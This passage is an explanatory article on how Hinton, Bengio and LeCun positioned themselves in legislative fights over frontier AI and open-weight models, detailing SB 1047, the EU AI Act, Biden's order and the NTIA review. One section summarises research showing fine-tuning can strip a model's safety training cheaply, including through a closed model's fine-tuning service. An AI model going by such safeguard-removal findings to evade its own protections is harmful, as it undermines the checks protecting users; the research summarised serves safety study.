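# Hinton, Bengio and LeCun in the legislative fights over frontier AI and open-weight models

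## The three researchers and the terms of the dispute

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who developed much of deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's artificial intelligence. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Since 2023 they have publicly disagreed over how the law should treat the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and whether companies should be free to publish such models for anyone to download. The disagreement peaked in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of models that cost more than $100 million to train. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) listed Hinton and Bengio among the bill's supporters and LeCun among its critics. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and the debate continued in other states, in Congress and abroad.

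### Three careers

A neural network, the kind of system used in deep learning, adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hinton championed this approach from the early 1980s, as GeekWire recounted when the three researchers won the Turing Award, and helped to establish backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to change each connection in a network to reduce its errors. LeCun's main early contribution, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun*, was the convolutional neural network, a design that searches for the same small patterns all over an image. Bengio did early work on networks that learn to represent words as lists of numbers, an ancestor of current language models. The Association for Computing Machinery, which gives the Turing Award, headed its announcement "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution" (ACM, 2019). Journalists have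 since turned that into "godfathers of AI". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, explained the label by Bengio's part in pioneering the systems that underlie today's models.

At the time of the award, Hinton was a vice-president at Google and an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider his employer. In October 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. The Nobel committee announced the prize nine days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so only supporters of later bills could point to a Nobel laureate.

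Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and for years led Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence that governments launched at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Hinton was among the senior advisers, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so Bengio speaks for himself when he endorses a bill. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal organisation that aims to build safer AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). By December 2026 he was its co-president and scientific director (Scott, 2026, *We need all hands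 on deck to head off AI risks*).

According to the World Economic Forum's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun joined New York University in 2003 and Meta, then called Facebook, in 2013. He was Meta's chief AI scientist throughout the fight over SB 1047. He announced his departure in November 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that within weeks he was in talks to raise money for a start-up at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion. The company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, works on "world models", systems meant to understand physics and plan actions. He is its executive chairman and remains a professor at New York University.

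Each of these posts gives legislators some reason to treat its holder's views with caution. LeCun had the most obvious interest in 2024, because his employer, Meta, was publishing its Llama models for anyone to download, and SB 1047 could have made that riskier. But he has kept the same position since leaving Meta, which is some evidence that the view was his own. Hinton had already left Google when he backed the bill. Bengio did not work for a large technology company, though since 2025 he has led an organisation that raises money on the premise that current AI is unsafe.

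### Weights and what it means to publish them

The dispute over publication is about a model's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. One version of Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive.

Producing the file is the expensive part. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. For each token, training takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction. The total, known as the model's training compute, was therefore about 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion operations, or 8.4 × 10²³. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can calculate it in advance, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model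 can do until it exists. SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was about 120 times Llama 2's total.

Changing a finished model costs far less than training one. Fine-tuning is further training on a small amount of data. Companies use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and outsiders can use it to undo that teaching. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which reviews experiments on removing safeguards, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Meta had reported about 1.7 million processor-hours for the original training. Even at an assumed rental price of one dollar an hour, that is more than 8,000 times as much. Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples to strip a model's safeguards, and Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken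 them by accident. These experiments show that refusals can be removed at little cost, but how much harm a model can then do depends on its capabilities.

When a company keeps a model's weights private, customers use the model through the company's computers. The company can watch for misuse, block an account, correct a fault for everybody at once, or switch the model off. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer gives up these controls. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people use it or delete the copies they already have. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models "come with no undo button." Licences are a weak substitute for technical control, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. *The 2026 Singapore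 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the risks of open-weight models as an international matter because they cross borders and nobody can reverse a release.

In exchange, researchers can study the model's inner workings, a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company, and a small firm can adapt it to a language or trade that the developer ignored. Keeping weights private doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhan and colleagues, also cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, removed a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service that its owner sold to customers. But the owner of a closed model can withdraw such a service, an option that the publisher of an open model doesn't have.

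Not everyone can run every open-weight model on their own machine. Some run on a personal device, but others need specialised hardware (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, forty times as many as the Llama 2 in the example above and too many to fit on any laptop. But people who lack the hardware can rent it, and the best open models are now close behind the best closed ones. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that they are four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

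Whether this justifies restrictions depends largely on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds beyond what existing tools and information make possible. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act if the evidence changed.

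### Open-weight and open-source

In much of the political argument, people use the phrase "open-source AI" for models that are only open-weight. For instance, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned in a 2024 letter, which Goldman quoted, that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI development". Strictly, an open-source model comes with the code, the information about its training data and the licence that people need to study, change and share it. Most well-known "open" models do not meet this definition, because their developers do not release the data and training code.

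James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that with the weights alone, you can run a model but cannot see how its makers built it or why it behaves as it does: "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." An outsider cannot check, for example, how the choice of training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions. Arguments from scientific openness therefore support publishing data and code, which few companies do, while the safety worry is about the weights, because a person needs them to run the model or remove its safeguards.

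### What the law can require

The bills draw on three legal tools. The first is transparency duties, which require a developer to disclose how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes, and which serious incidents have occurred. These duties usually come with protection for employees who report problems. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found three states considering frontier bills of roughly this kind in 2025, and distinguished them from laws that create new substantive rules or liability for harm. A developer can meet most transparency duties and still publish its model's weights. Incident reporting is the difficult part, because the developer cannot see what people do with their copies.

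Whether a developer is liable for harm depends on the legal standard. Under reasonable care, the ordinary standard, a developer is liable only if it was careless, while under strict liability it must pay however careful it was. American law applies strict liability to activities such as blasting with dynamite, and Hendrix (2026), in *At NCSL, Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers*, reports that the legal scholar Keith Porcaro would extend it to advanced AI. The final version of SB 1047 used reasonable care. Under either standard, it is hard to decide who should pay when a third party downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and does damage with the result.

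Prior approval, or licensing, forbids an act until a public authority permits it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors this way. Of the three tools, licensing best suits the irreversibility of publishing weights because it applies before release. It also gives officials the most power over what people may publish, which raises a constitutional problem in the United States. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should contain free-speech protections whether or not they do. Some bills restrict release without requiring a licence. SB 1047 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but left them to make that judgement first, with the state's attorney general able to sue.

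Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, so Congress could use it to cancel any law that results from the state bills Hinton and Bengio have supported. Fu and Phillips-Robins show that Congress has normally replaced the state rules it removes with a federal rule. When Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, for example, President Obama signed a much weaker national standard less than a month after the state law took effect. A 2025 attempt to restrict state AI laws offered no such replacement, and the Senate defeated it that July. People who say they favour preemption may therefore mean either a single national safety standard or no standard at all.

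### Where each man stands

Hinton wants governments to compel the developers of the most powerful models to take safety seriously. Hendrix reported that he defended regulation at a conference of state legislators in July 2026. Hinton opposes publishing the weights of the largest models and has compared doing so to selling fissile material.

Bengio wants binding duties on frontier developers and international oversight. In October 2026, he and Hinton signed a letter calling for an international body to track failures to contain AI systems (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Bengio accepts the open release of most models but does not think companies alone should decide when one is too dangerous to publish.

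LeCun thinks the law should regulate how people use AI, not research or the models themselves. He wants weights to stay freely available because he believes restrictions would leave a few companies in control. He made this accusation against Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, in a November 2026 post quoted in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026).

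## 2023: released weights become a question for lawmakers

### From the Llama leak to Llama 2

Few legislators had reason to think about model weights before February 2023, when Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta meant to share the models only with researchers whose applications it approved, but within days somebody posted the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

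Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Judiciary subcommittee for privacy and technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about LLaMA in a letter dated 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023). They demanded to know how many researchers had received the model's weights, what Meta had done to stop the weights from spreading, and whether it had a policy for deciding that a model was too capable to publish. The senators granted that openness helps outsiders find flaws and keeps a few large firms from dominating the field. But they wrote that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread and seemed to have done no meaningful risk assessment. They also noted that LeCun had called open models key to Meta's commercial success.

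The senators' main example was a note from a supposed son begging for money, which LLaMA wrote and ChatGPT refused to write. The example was weak because LLaMA was a raw model that Meta had not trained to refuse requests, and a fraudster hardly needs AI to write such a note. Their argument that a published model stays available to criminals was stronger.

Open-source advocates told VentureBeat that the letter threatened their community, and Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science. On 18 July it released Llama 2, this time for commercial use as well as research. Anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights. Llama 2 was not strictly open-source, because the licence prohibited certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Meta (2023) published a statement of support for its approach, signed by academics, the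 heads of Y Combinator and Scale AI, and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. A week later, Bengio went to the Senate to argue for limits.

### Two testimonies

Bengio testified before Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee on 25 July. In the *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he listed four things that governments could influence: who has access to powerful AI, whether it behaves as intended, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. Publishing weights most directly affects access, and Bengio compared powerful AI to passenger jets, which very few people may fly.

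Bengio proposed that once models passed a "critical threshold of competency", only licensed people and organisations should have access to a trained model or its source code. Developers would register any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, document their safety analysis before training and again before deployment, and submit to independent audits. Bengio recognised that licensing could concentrate power in a few corporations, so he wanted a substantial fraction of licence holders to have a duty to spread the benefits, through public funding or public-good objectives. The scheme's effect on open release would depend on where the threshold lay, which he did not specify.

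At the hearing, Bengio called himself "a staunch advocate of open source" and said that only a tiny minority of published code was potentially dangerous, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*. He wanted the government, rather than each company, to define a dangerous system. He also quoted a comparison with nuclear bombs that he had heard from Hinton. Dario Amodei of Anthropic conceded that the open models released so far posed relatively limited risks, but thought that further scaling would lead somewhere very dangerous. LeCun would attack Amodei's testimony three years later. The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested making those who publish open models liable for misuse, and nobody on the panel defended Meta's policy.

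LeCun did so eight weeks later, before the Senate Intelligence Committee. In the *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he argued that open release would make AI safer and more widely available. He said outsiders would test a published model and help fix its weaknesses, and businesses that couldn't afford to train a model could build on it. He cited the internet, which runs largely on open-source software, as a precedent, but he did not think that every model "can or should be open sourced". He praised the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had obtained from Meta and six other companies in July, and welcomed common standards for transparency and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

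LeCun went further under questioning, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023). When Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether he wanted the law to require openness, LeCun said no, but added that openness should not be "regulated out of existence" either. He expected AI assistants to handle everyone's dealings with the digital world one day, and said it would be too dangerous for such a store of human knowledge to be proprietary. This reminded Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, of social media companies that had promised to democratise access and work out the guardrails later. Asked whether vendors alone should judge the risks, LeCun replied that regulation already exists for products such as driver-assistance systems, but he did not say who should check a model before its developer publishes the weights. Another witness, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, preferred that researchers use powerful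 models through an interface the developer controls.

| | Bengio, July 2023 | LeCun, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the most capable models | For licence holders only, past a threshold of competency | Open base models for industry to build on, alongside some proprietary ones |
| Duties on developers | Registration, documentation and independent audits, with criminal law against dangerous systems | Voluntary commitments, plus common standards for transparency and red teaming |
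| Protection against concentrated power | Public-good duties for many licence holders | Wide access to the models themselves |
| International rules | A treaty and a UN agency like the one for nuclear energy | Common standards, set above all by democracies |

LeCun's best evidence, which he gave to Senator Martin Heinrich, was that open language models had been available for three years before Llama and the harm had not materialised. He described the first Llama as a controlled release to vetted researchers and did not mention that it had leaked. For Llama 2, he cited thousands of hours of red teaming and a trial by friendly hackers at the DEF CON conference. But DEF CON took place in August, more than three weeks after Llama 2's release, so Meta could use the hackers' findings only in later versions.

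The harmless record of weak models is also little evidence that much stronger ones are safe, and Bengio expected stronger models soon. In the *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum that December, he recalled that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten.

Bengio and LeCun disagreed more about policy than about timelines. Bengio testified that he, Hinton and LeCun all thought human-level AI plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. LeCun stressed how far current systems were from human intelligence, but he too suggested "a decade or two" when he imagined machines reaching it. Bengio thought some errors might be irreparable and wanted checks before release. LeCun argued that good people with AI outnumber bad people with AI and have more resources, so they can use it to defeat attacks. That argument works for spam,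 where an occasional filter failure does little harm, but it is less reassuring for a biological weapon, where defenders may not get a second chance.

### The letters of autumn 2023

Hinton did not testify at either hearing, but in October he and Bengio published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* with other researchers. They asked governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to require controls on access to them.

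A reply of sorts came on 31 October, the eve of the Bletchley Park summit, in Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but observed that the same was true of proprietary ones. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society. The statement had 1,821 signatures, and Mozilla lists 82 of the signatories by name beneath the text. LeCun is seventeenth on that list. Bengio and Hinton are not on it, though two researchers from Bengio's institute, Mila, are. The signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open-source AI, so a person could sign while favouring restrictions on a few very capable models.

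The investors' letter was a more direct attack on regulation. Andreessen Horowitz sent it to President Biden in early November, in response to an executive order he had just signed. LeCun signed the letter, but Hinton and Bengio did not. According to the Press Herald, the other signatories included Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told the newspaper that reporting to the government would make AI harder and more expensive to develop, and that the order could affect the open-source community.

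The letter's signatories also wrongly told Biden that recent advances had "resolved" the black box problem, which is that even developers can't fully explain how their AI models reach an answer. *Lies and deception*, a polemic against the firm's later campaign over SB 1047, quotes a Google DeepMind specialist who called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Casado eventually retracted it. The programmer John Carmack, who had also signed, admitted that it was wrong and said he had not proofread the letter. LeCun's signature was more damaging, since a president's staff could reasonably assume that a Turing laureate had checked the science.

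### Biden's order and the NTIA's advice

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, public health or safety, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, because users might remove them. The order did not ban open release or require a licence for it.

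Developers had to report their training plans, their safety tests and how they protected the weights. Until officials set a permanent threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological data. Biden also gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights, and on possible policies for them.

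In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani sorted policies that might affect openness into six categories and found that the executive order included provisions from five. They judged the order good news on paper, but said much would depend on the details.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, opened the consultation in early 2024. In its request for comments, the NTIA noted that fine-tuning was becoming cheaper and that nobody monitors how people use open models, which could make it easier to produce fake intimate images or mass disinformation. Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, responded with a joint letter urging the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" before regulating publication. LeCun was blunter in a post quoted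 by Fortune (2024), complaining of heavy lobbying to ban or limit open-source AI, some of it based on "the fantasy of existential risk".

On 30 July 2024, the NTIA published its advice to monitor open weights but not yet restrict them. Officials weighed the marginal risk of open models, compared with closed models, search engines and other technology, against the benefits to research, competition and privacy. They found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. They proposed that the government collect evidence through research and tests of leading models, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access or take other measures if a model crossed them.

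LeCun's side got the immediate result it wanted. Bengio's side valued the report for the monitoring, which needed money, staff and an administration that wanted it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty. The order had not limited publishers' freedom to release open weights, so its repeal gave them no new freedom, but the government lost the rule that entitled it to early notice of a dangerous model.

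### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union did write binding rules. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act dealt mainly with uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models that applied however customers used the models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, lobbied against the duties with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Both O and Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister at the time, had signed Mozilla's statement.

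LeCun had told the Senate that European start-ups and industry were united against the bill because of its details, though he called his knowledge of it superficial. He preferred to regulate only the uses of AI, which would have removed the foundation-model duties entirely. Bengio had asked the Senate for mandatory rules "beyond voluntary guidelines", and in their October paper he and Hinton wanted governments to enforce safety standards. Both requests were incompatible with self-regulation by code of conduct.

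The negotiators settled on two tiers that December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. It must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless the model is open source. To qualify for that exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The training data can stay private, so the legal test is looser than the strict definition of open source. It still excludes some well-known open-weight models, because under the Commission's 2025 guidelines a licence that limits user numbers, like Llama 2's, does not qualify.

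The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, about twelve times Llama 2's total. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act doesn't forbid publication, but a developer may find it hard to show that it has reduced a risk when users can remove the safeguards. These duties, which a code of practice explains in detail, took effect in August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

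In July 2024, a week before the NTIA reported, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That was nearly four times the European limit but well short of 10²⁶, the number Biden had used and California's legislators were by then writing into SB 1047.

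## What SB 1047 required and how it applied to open weights

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 for the next generation of models, and it would not have applied to Llama 3.1. A month before Meta released Llama 3.1, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in its analysis *SB 1047* (2024) that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing that would bring them under the bill.

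### From SB 294 to the first draft

Wiener published an outline in September 2023 as SB 294, an "intent bill", which California legislators sometimes use to collect comments before writing a full law. Companies would have to test their most advanced models for dangers and tell the state how they would respond to any they found, and they would be liable for foreseeable harm, according to *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, a press release from his office. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a frontier model. The state would also create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small developers.

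These ideas carried over into SB 1047, which Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it. The first version, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train in 2024, and to any model likely to perform as well as those. It set no minimum cost, so it would have reached cheaper models as developers learned to get the same performance from less computing.

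Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as making it significantly easier to use a biological weapon. The developer would certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not make the determination had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and test it after training.

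Two definitions in this draft were alarming for anyone who published weights. A "derivative model" included any modified copy, no matter how much work others had put into it, so the original developer might have been responsible for a system that others had largely built. "Full shutdown" meant stopping all copies on computers in the custody or control of "a person", without specifying which person. If that included strangers' computers, a developer could not have published the weights of any model that lacked a positive safety determination.

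### The June amendments

Wiener first changed the definition of a covered model so that a model had to cost more than $100 million to train as well as exceed 10²⁶ operations. He also deleted the provision about models of similar performance. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said at a town hall, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* attributed the change to critics who feared that many smaller models would soon qualify.

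The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who favoured the bill, thought this was a serious loss. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he pointed out that computing keeps getting cheaper, so $100 million would buy more of it every year and stronger models would escape the law. He expected the price of 10²⁶ operations to fall below $100 million before the end of 2024, after which the dollar figure would be the only threshold that mattered.

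Wiener made two further changes for open-source developers. If somebody fine-tuned a model using more than 25% of the computing that had gone into the original, the result stopped being a derivative and became that person's responsibility. The shutdown duty now applied only to computers controlled by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. Mowshowitz believed Wiener had always intended this limit, but he noted the drawback of exempting developers of open models precisely because they could not do what the safety rule was for.

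The Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, rewrote the bill again on 18 June. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained of a catch-22: developers had to test a model before they were allowed to train it. The committee responded by abolishing the exemption for models that developers certified as safe, so that everyone who trained a covered model had the same duties. It also made outside audits compulsory and replaced an instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a prohibition. It excluded derivatives outside the developer's control from the shutdown provisions and promised open-source users that "the models they download will not contain an immutable kill switch".

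The committee also replaced the 25% rule with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. This left the original developer responsible for other people's fine-tuning until it used almost a third of the computing needed to make a covered model. Yet OpenAI had told its customers that 50 to 100 examples were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. The committee conceded in its analysis that developers might be unable to guarantee a model's safety against as much modification as the threshold allowed: "It is not clear that this is possible." To address this, it let the regulator revise the threshold from 2027.

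### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

Anthropic (2024), which might have had to obey the law, made the most influential request for changes. In a letter of 23 July, it offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of amendments. It accepted that frontier developers should publish safety plans and bear some liability if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe. But it opposed letting the state sue over a plan's content before anything had gone wrong, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Ten days later, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a hostile letter attacking the perjury clause and the regulator's discretion, among other things.

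Wiener announced his response on 15 August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, described the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where he was a lawyer. Compared with the two letters, they show whose requests succeeded:

- **The regulator.** Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, as Anthropic had asked. He gave its main powers to the state's existing Government Operations Agency, but kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's rules.
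- **Perjury.** Anthropic had asked him to remove it and Andreessen Horowitz had condemned it. Developers would now send the attorney general a "statement of compliance", subject to existing law on false documents.
- **Suits before harm.** The attorney general could now seek civil penalties from a developer for unsafe practices only if they had caused harm or created an imminent threat. This too was Anthropic's request, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* called it the most significant amendment.
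- **Reasonable care.** Developers had previously had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause catastrophe, a standard Anthropic had criticised. Wiener substituted reasonable care. He also made the quality of a developer's safety protocol relevant to whether it had met that standard, as Anthropic had proposed.
- **Fine-tuning.** Anthropic wanted a fine-tuned model to count as new only if the work cost $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever was greater. Wiener adopted a flat $10 million, which Calvin presented as protection for the open-source ecosystem.

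Wiener also removed a rule on uniform pricing that Anthropic and start-ups disliked. He refused Anthropic's requests to drop the identity checks on cloud customers and to extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. In its August 2024 letter on the amended bill, Anthropic said that the bill could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks, but complained that officials could still use the audits and the Government Operations Agency to intervene before any harm occurred.

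### The bill as passed

In its final form, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) kept both thresholds for a covered model, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million. Developers had to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing, so a company could not avoid coverage by owning cheap hardware. A fine-tuned version of a covered model became a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could rise only with inflation.

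The bill was meant to prevent four kinds of "critical harm". The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third was the same level of harm caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious enough crime. The fourth was any other harm of comparable gravity, although Anthropic had asked Wiener to delete this clause as vague.

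The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's model had not caused or "materially enabled". Calvin gave the example of a criminal who used a developer's model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. Under the law, that developer would not be responsible for the harm. These exclusions made marginal risk part of the legal test, as advocates of open weights had long wanted.

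Before training a model, a developer had to have protections in place against its theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for dangerous capabilities, including those that someone might add by modifying the model later. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety.

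Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It also had to make harmful actions traceable to the model as far as reasonably possible. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model or use it commercially. No official had to approve a release, and Wiener told the town hall audience he had rejected proposals for licensing.

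After release, the developer had to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior executive and, from 2026, commission an outside audit every year. It also had 72 hours to report any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of weights or a failure of a model's controls.

Employees and contractors who worked on these risks could take concerns to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner, and the developer could not punish them for it. The protection applied even if the developer had broken no law or the dangerous model was too small for the bill to cover. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

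If a violation caused injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could ask a court for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and an injunction ordering the developer to change or stop its conduct. Cloud companies that failed to check their customers faced much smaller fines, up to $50,000 for a first violation.

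### A worked example

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1, and later those of a much larger successor, which two outside firms then fine-tune. The successor took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and cost $150 million, so each dollar bought about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The table applies that rate to the outside firms, except in the last row, where the price of computing has since halved.

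| Model | Operations | Computing cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-class model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Irrelevant | Not covered |
| Open successor | 2 × 10²⁶ | $150 million | Covered model |
| Successor, fine-tuned by the first firm | 6.7 × 10²⁴ extra | $5 million | Not a new covered model |
| Successor, fine-tuned by the second firm | 1.6 × 10²⁵ extra | $12 million | Not a new covered model |
| The same $12 million job at half the price of computing | 3.2 × 10²⁵ extra | $12 million | New covered model |

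A company would have had no duties under SB 1047 for a Llama-class model, because training one took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. People who fine-tuned the model would have had none either, unless they trained it so much further that it became a covered model itself. Andreessen Horowitz's letter wrongly counted Llama 3.1 among at least three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That threshold applied only to computing used to fine-tune a covered model, and Llama 3.1 was not a fine-tuned version of one.

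For the successor, the company owes the full set of duties, from the protocol before training to the yearly audits. Its shutdown duty applies to the copies it runs itself. If it breaks the law and harm follows, the penalty could reach $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. Damages could be far higher, because a critical harm measured in money starts at $500 million.

**The $5 million fine-tune.** The outside firm has no duties under the bill, though ordinary criminal and negligence law still applies to it. The position of the successor's developer is less certain because of what looks like a drafting mistake. In June, "covered model derivative" included every copy fine-tuned below the threshold. The August text also added the $10 million figure to this definition. Read literally, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the work had cost more than $10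 million, so the $5 million version was neither a covered model nor a derivative.

Probably nobody intended this. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned document apparently from the sponsors, describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model. A court would have had good reason to adopt that reading, because the bill instructed courts to interpret it liberally. Even on the literal reading, the company had to take reasonable care that the successor itself did not materially enable a critical harm, and supplying the model that somebody else made dangerous could count as enabling one.

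A firm that spends $12 million on fine-tuning passes the $10 million threshold, but at the successor's computing price it would need to spend $22.5 million to reach 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its model is therefore still a derivative, and the original developer must still take reasonable care over it. If computing costs half as much, $12 million passes both thresholds, and the firm becomes a developer that must have its own protocol, tests, audits and reports. Under Anthropic's formula it would not have become a developer, since 10% of the successor's cost is $15 million.

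### What this meant for open release

By August, SB 1047's full shutdown requirement covered only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so the objection that the bill required a kill switch in every downloaded model was false. The duty to report incidents involving derivatives had the same limit. Cloud companies had to be able to cut off any customer who rented enough computing to train a covered model, which could include a customer running a downloaded copy, but very few customers rent that much.

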